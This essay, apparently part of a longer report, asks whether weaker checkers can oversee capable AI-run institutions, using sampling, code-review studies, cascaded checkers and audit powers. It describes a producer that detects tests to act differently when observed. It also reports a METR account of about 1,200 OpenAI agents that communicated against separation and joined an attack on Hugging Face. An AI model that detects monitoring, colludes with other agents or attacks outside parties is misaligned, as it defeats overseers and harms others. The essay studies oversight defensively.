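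The scheme ended around the time the Federal Court ruled it unlawful, and the government agreed to a A$1.2 billion settlement in 2020. Investigations into responsibility took even longer. The National Anti-Corruption Commission (2026) reported on six people's conduct in March 2026, more than six years after averaging stopped. Claimants had the capability to check, but the check failed on the fifth premise of the argument for weaker checkers, that a failed check has consequences.

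### When measurement can replace expertise

| Case | Skill the check took | Cost of the check | What the checker needed besides skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volkswagen | Measuring emissions | About $69,000 | Cars to test, and a regulator that could demand answers |
| Madoff | Knowing how trades settle | A letter and the time to study the reply | A right to see the depository's records, and willingness to act on them |
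| 737 MAX | Aircraft and software engineering | Enough specialists to follow the design | Full information from Boeing |
| Drug approval | Medicine, statistics and pharmacology | Several million dollars | Patient data and the power to refuse |
| Robodebt | Arithmetic | Little calculation, but hours spent finding old records | A way to stop the whole scheme |

Independent measurement let people check Volkswagen without most of the producer's expertise, and could have done the same with Madoff, because both made claims about facts that others could observe. Someone could measure a car's exhaust without Volkswagen's cooperation, or check whether Madoff's shares were at the depository. A checker still had to know how to measure exhaust or read a settlement record, but those skills are easier to acquire than the ability to design an engine or consistently beat the stock market.

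Robodebt shows that an independent record can also mislead. The tax office's annual figures came from outside the welfare department and could be perfectly accurate, but they didn't show what someone earned in a particular fortnight. A more powerful computer would have produced the wrong debts faster, because the gap was in what the evidence measured.

Measurement couldn't replace expertise for the 737 MAX because people needed an answer about a rare failure before it happened. Drug manufacturers do most of the measuring themselves, and reviewers have to judge whether they measured the right patients, for long enough, in a way that supports their claims. In both cases the checkers needed training in the same fields as the producer but didn't need to be able to build the whole product, so "matching expertise" is slightly too strong even for these two cases. The FAA needed people who could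 follow Boeing's engineers, which takes less expertise than designing an airliner but much more than a citizens' group would have.

These are also famous cases, and the right measurement is easy to name now that we know what went wrong. Before anyone suspected Volkswagen, a regulator with $69,387 to spend could have tested brakes, airbags or fuel consumption instead. Such a comparison also can't include undiscovered frauds or the many routine checks that prevented a scandal.

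### How an AI-run institution would differ

People ran all five institutions, although Robodebt automated much of its work. The producers knew things that the checkers didn't, but weren't much more intelligent than the checkers. Volkswagen's engineers and the university's diesel specialists could have done each other's jobs with some training. The cases are therefore good evidence that a checker can overcome a lack of information, but much weaker evidence that it can overcome a large gap in ability.

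A more capable producer might also have detected the road test. Volkswagen's software checked for the conditions of a fixed laboratory routine. On the road, the two Volkswagens had equipment attached to their exhausts and were about a tenth heavier than the weight set for the laboratory test. Software that detected these differences could have reduced emissions during the road test too. The university's measurements would still have been accurate, but they would not have shown what the cars emitted in ordinary driving.

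Investigators also relied on people inside these institutions. Volkswagen's engineers eventually admitted what they had done, Madoff confessed, and 115 witnesses gave evidence to the Robodebt inquiry. A mostly automated agency would have fewer people who could admit wrongdoing or give evidence.

The depository's records were useful against Madoff because a separate organisation kept them. If an AI-run bank and its depository used the same model, both could make the same mistakes, and courts might trust the depository's records as readily as they trusted Horizon's.

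An AI system would be easier to check in one way, because a regulator could rerun it on the same application with one detail changed. Nobody could do that with Boeing's engineers or Madoff's staff. But while the depository kept a record of Madoff's shares, no outside body keeps a record of how disabled a claimant really is.

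## Can cheap checks keep up with what AI-run institutions produce?

A check that takes little skill still takes time, and an AI-run institution can make more claims than people have time to check. If checking one of the benefits agency's decisions takes ten minutes, checking all 1,000,000 takes about 167,000 hours, or a year's work for 104 people. If better models let the agency decide three million cases a year, checking them all would take 312 people, even though each check is no harder.

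Checking a random sample avoids most of this work. For a basic test of the claim that fewer than 1% of decisions are wrong, an auditor needs to check 299 random decisions, which takes about 50 hours at ten minutes each. But the auditor needs a separate sample for each claim, so if 200 regional offices each make this claim about their own decisions, the auditor has to check nearly 60,000 decisions, a year's work for six people. Whenever the agency changes its model, the auditor also needs new samples, because the old model's decisions aren't good evidence about the new one.

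A sample also leaves most errors uncorrected. If an auditor finds 30 errors in a sample of 1,000 decisions, about 30,000 of the agency's million decisions are probably wrong, but the auditor has identified only 30 of the affected claimants.

### What happened to review when output doubled

Software companies already have this problem. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a company whose technology chief announced in June 2025 that engineers should use AI to double their output within a year. The company measured output by the number of pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program that colleagues can review before accepting them. The study covered 196,212 pull requests from 802 developers.

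At one company, the average active developer went from 21 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44 in April 2026. By then, AI wrote about 90% of the pull requests, according to the company's own labels. Total pull requests rose to 3.1 times their earlier level, but the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times its earlier level, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
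|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review that included a written comment | About 39% | About 21% |
| An AI review | About 19% | About 84% |

The percentages understate the change. For every 100 pull requests before, there were 310 afterwards, so the number that no person reviewed rose from about 11 to about 99. People commented on more pull requests in total than before, but they couldn't keep pace with the AI.

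He and colleagues found no sudden fall in quality. Developers reversed accepted changes no more often than before, and fixes were no more likely than new features to follow soon after an AI-written change. Perhaps the AI reviewers worked well, or the human reviews that disappeared had rarely caught anything. But these measures miss security holes that nobody has noticed and code that will be hard to maintain. The company was also an unusually favourable case, with many new projects and no limit on spending on AI tools.

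The reviewers at this company were engineers checking other engineers' work, so a lack of expertise doesn't explain why they fell behind. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found a less consistent pattern in public AI projects from 224 organisations. People reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no sign of AI use, and the share was typically about 8 percentage points lower for those with such signs. The difference disappeared when the analysis weighted the results by contributor, so a few very productive contributors may account for it.

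Interviews in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) suggest that teams may adopt AI code review because they already have too much code to read. However, the paper found no support for the idea that AI review removes this difficulty.

### Is human checking the scarce resource?

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) argues that people's capacity to verify AI's work will become the main limit on economic growth. In the paper's model, the cost of automating a task keeps falling as computing power and knowledge accumulate, while the cost of verifying the result depends on human time and experience. More and more tasks therefore become cheap to automate but too expensive to verify. A company can still profit from automating these tasks without verifying the results, because other people bear much of the risk.

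Catalini and colleagues also expect the supply of good checkers to shrink. The people who hear the benefits agency's appeals might have learned the job by deciding ordinary cases, and if models decide all of those, nobody gets that training. The researchers also warn against relying on AI to check AI, because shared blind spots would create false confidence. The experiments on correlated errors support that warning.

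The model is most convincing when a person has to judge each result separately, but human checking doesn't always grow with output. A lawyer needs to check the agency's payment program only once for each version of the rule, and nobody has to read a proof that Lean accepts. In these cases, human effort depends mainly on the number of rules or statements, so institutions could reduce it a lot by making fewer, more general claims. That works much less well for disability decisions, where each case may need its own judgement.

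The results from He and colleagues also count somewhat against the prediction that unverified work builds up hidden problems, since people reviewed a smaller share of the changes and the company's quality measures stayed flat. But Catalini and colleagues expect this kind of measure to miss the damage. A better test would be for engineers to re-examine a random sample of accepted changes a year later and compare those that people had reviewed with those that only AI had reviewed.

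### Reading 70,000 messages in six days

In July 2026, about 1,200 AI agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how three outside researchers tried to establish what had happened. (METR is a research organisation that evaluates AI systems.)

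The researchers spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. OpenAI gave them 1.2 million log entries, which contained the messages and files, and about 1,300 records of individual agents' actions and reasoning. Many of these records were millions of tokens long. The researchers also spoke to nine OpenAI staff in some depth, but they couldn't search OpenAI's systems themselves or question the main model involved.

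If all three had done nothing but read for ten hours a day, they would have had about nine seconds for each message or file. Instead, they had AI agents do most of the reading, using about $400,000 worth of computing that OpenAI provided free. The researchers checked what they could by hand, but the agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, much of it hard to follow. Some of the agents' mistakes went unnoticed for a while, and METR expects that others remain.

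The agents doing the reading ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, as did about 5% of the agents in the attack. METR found that the model often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about, and in one case failed to make clear that an agent's conduct was malicious and deceptive. METR saw no sign that the model lied in its analysis but couldn't rule it out.

A random sample helped the researchers check whether OpenAI had handed over enough records. On the first two visits, they had records for only about 285 agents, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the attack. After the researchers pointed out the limits of this selection, OpenAI provided a much larger set. They then drew 100 messages at random and looked for the record of the agent that had written each one. From this they estimated that the agents in their records had written well over 95% of the relevant messages, although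 parts of many records were missing.

The investigation didn't cover some of the most important questions, such as whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, how training had produced the behaviour, and whether OpenAI's planned remedies would work. According to The Decoder, METR says a full investigation of an incident like this could take weeks or months.

METR says it couldn't have done the work in that time without AI. This is encouraging for outside checkers with a large budget, but it is poor evidence that checkers could manage with only a laptop. The researchers needed a model almost as advanced as the ones they were investigating, and the company under investigation supplied the model, the computing power and the records.

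### Passing doubtful cases to a stronger checker

Checkers can save effort by using a cheap tool for the easy cases and people for the rest. Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues (2026), in *When to Trust the Cheap Check*, work out when to do this. The weak checker gives each claim a score *w* between 0 and 1, which is its estimate of the probability that the claim is right. Two thresholds then decide what happens:

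- If *w* is above the higher threshold, accept the claim.
- If *w* is below the lower threshold, reject it.
- If *w* is in between, ask the strong checker.

The best thresholds depend on the costs. Suppose a ten-minute review by a person costs £10, accepting a wrong decision costs £200 and rejecting a right one costs £50. If *w* is the probability that the decision is right, the expected cost without a review is (1 − *w*) × £200 for accepting it and *w* × £50 for rejecting it. Accepting is cheaper than a review when *w* is above 0.95, rejecting is cheaper when *w* is below 0.2, and a review is the cheapest option in between.

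This calculation works only if the scores are accurate, so that about 80% of the claims with a score of 0.8 are right. The scores also have to be decisive. A tool that gives every claim 0.8 could be perfectly accurate on average and still save no work, because it would send every claim to a person.

In practice nobody knows at the start how accurate the scores are, so Kiyani and colleagues' method adjusts the thresholds as it runs and sends a few randomly chosen cases to the strong checker even when the weak one is confident. Without those random checks, nobody would learn that the weak checker was confidently accepting wrong claims, the kind an adversary tries to produce.

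One test of the method used small sudoku puzzles, which a language model solved one digit at a time. With the strong checker reviewing every step, the model solved 44.2% of the puzzles and needed 5.32 strong checks per puzzle. With the two thresholds, it solved 43.1% and needed 2.87 strong checks, 46% fewer. With the weak checker alone, it solved 33.6%. On the hardest maths problems, the weak checker's scores were less decisive, so reducing the number of strong checks lowered accuracy more. Cutting them from 2.8 to 2 per problem lowered accuracy from 63.5% to 60%.

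Suppose a tool classifies 95% of the benefits agency's decisions with high confidence. People would review the other 50,000 and a random 1% of the high-confidence ones, which adds 9,500. At ten minutes each, that is a year's work for about six people, compared with the 104 needed to review every decision.

However, the guarantees of Kiyani and colleagues hold only on average. If the method limits false acceptances to 5% of 10,000 wrong decisions, it could still accept 500 of them, and all 500 might concern people with the same rare illness. The regulator could set separate thresholds for different groups, but would need enough strong checks in each group to set them properly. The method also treats the strong checker's verdict as the truth, which is reasonable for sudoku but much less so for doctors assessing a disability.

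### Patrols and complaints

A regulator can also let the people affected decide where it should look. *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (McCubbins and Schwartz, 1984) contrasted "police patrols" with "fire alarms" as ways for the American Congress to supervise government agencies. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare describe patrols as centralised and active, with legislators reading documents, commissioning studies, observing agencies at work and holding hearings. For fire alarms, legislators set up a system for citizens and interest groups to watch the agencies and raise problems. According to Wikisum's *McCubbins and Schwartz*, a set of student notes, Congress prefers to leave oversight to third parties through fire alarms.

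The contrast is relevant to the capability gap because officials usually know more about their subject than legislators do. *Learning from Oversight* (Lupia and McCubbins, 1994) describes scholars who assume that officials will use this expertise to mislead legislators, and who conclude that delegating power to officials means giving it up. A fire alarm can avoid this problem because a claimant can notice that her payment hasn't arrived without knowing as much as the agency.

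Checks of random samples tend to miss rare harms and harms that never appear in the files, such as when a form puts people off applying.

Complaints can reveal both of these, but only if the victims know something is wrong and are willing to say so. A woman whose payment is £3 a week too low because of a hidden rule may have no reason to suspect it. Someone refused for a plausible reason won't know that the agency accepts similar applications from another group. People who receive too much rarely complain, and some who receive too little are too ill or frightened to complain.

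Suppose the agency makes 10,000 wrong decisions, half of them overpayments that nobody reports. If 40% of the underpaid claimants notice and half of those complain, the regulator hears about 1,000 errors, or one in ten. Complainants are also likely to be more confident and better advised than those who stay silent, so the 1,000 cases could mislead the regulator about who is being harmed.

AI could make complaining much easier, which would help people who struggle with official letters, but it could also overwhelm the regulator. If everyone's AI assistant automatically appeals every refusal, the regulator has many more appeals to check, and an appeal no longer indicates that the claimant has found a problem.

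Complaints and random checks work better together. If several people with the same illness complain, the regulator can draw a random sample of decisions about that illness, which is far more likely to reveal a hidden rule than a sample of all decisions. The agency can also make harms easier to see by sending everyone the worksheet for their payment. Random checks can look for overpayments and other errors that nobody has a reason to report.

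### Why nobody may bother to check

Checkers can also lose the incentive to check when an institution is usually right. *It Takes Two* (Zhao, Chen and Zhou, 2024) analyses this problem, known as the verifier's dilemma, in blockchains, where computers have to check each other's records without a central authority. If producers never cheat because they expect checkers to catch them, a checker who cares only about money can save effort by reporting "pass" without looking. But if checkers stop looking, producers can cheat without being caught.

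Zhao and colleagues prove that no system of rewards and penalties can make honesty on both sides stable if the checker can report only pass or fail, honest work always passes, and checking uses resources. "Stable" here means that neither side could gain by changing only its own behaviour.

Suppose checking a file costs a reviewer £10 worth of effort, and the regulator pays £500 for each error found. If 3% of the files are wrong, the expected reward for checking one is £15, so checking is worthwhile. If the agency improves until only 1% are wrong, the expected reward falls to £5 and the reviewer has no financial reason to look. The regulator could raise the payment, but no fixed amount would be enough if the error rate kept falling.

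One remedy is to plant errors. If the regulator puts known mistakes into 3% of the files, the expected reward for checking a file never falls below £15, even if the agency makes no mistakes. The regulator can also use the planted errors to estimate how much the reviewer misses. In a batch of 3,000 files with 90 planted errors, a reviewer who finds 81 is missing about one in ten errors of that kind. But the reviewer may be much worse at finding errors that the regulator didn't think to plant. Rewards for the 90 errors could also cost up to £45,000, more than the £30,000 of effort needed to check the whole batch.

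A blockchain may have no trusted party who knows the right answers, so Zhao and colleagues propose paying each checker according to how its report compares with the others'. Their model assumes that the checkers observe independently. Two reviewers who ask the same AI model about a file may agree without either having learned anything about it.

Real reviewers have other reasons to do their job, including professional pride and concern for claimants. But people find it hard to concentrate on files that are nearly always right. A claimants' association faces a similar dilemma, because people benefit from its checks on the agency even if they don't contribute to the cost.

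### Who can demand records and act on them

The fifth premise of the argument for weaker checkers is that someone runs the checks and that a failed check has consequences. METR's investigation depended on OpenAI's consent. OpenAI set the dates the investigation could cover, and the two agreed on seven questions in advance. OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the published report, apart from a general description of the scope and terms. METR says OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions except where the report notes it. But METR also acknowledges that the risk of discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future affected some of its judgements during editing.

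Some governments have given themselves stronger powers. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the EU's rules on general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks. It can demand documents from a developer, evaluate a model and impose fines. In Illinois, an audit requirement for AI developers is due to start in 2028.

Both sets of rules apply to the companies that develop AI, not to every institution that uses it. If the benefits agency bought its model from a large developer, the Commission could use these powers to ask the developer how it had tested the model, but not to make the agency explain why it refused a particular claimant or to draw a random sample of the agency's decisions. An audit of the developer also wouldn't show whether the agency had given the model the wrong income figures or an unlawful instruction. The EU has separate rules for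 organisations that use AI for high-risk purposes.

An auditor of the agency would need a legal right to choose which files to examine, to receive them by a deadline and to publish the findings without the agency's approval. The auditor, or a court, would also need the power to make the agency act on them. Claimants who won their cases against Robodebt couldn't stop the scheme for everyone else. A law could instead set the consequences in advance, as in election audits, where a suspicious sample leads to a full count. For example, if more than a set number of sampled decisions were wrong, the agency would have to stop issuing automatic refusals of that kind and recheck the earlier ones.

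Rechecking a whole year's decisions would take the 167,000 hours of work that the sample was meant to avoid, though sending people only the doubtful cases could reduce that. The law would have to specify who pays for the work. Otherwise, an agency without the money would have a strong reason to dispute the sample instead of correcting its own mistakes.
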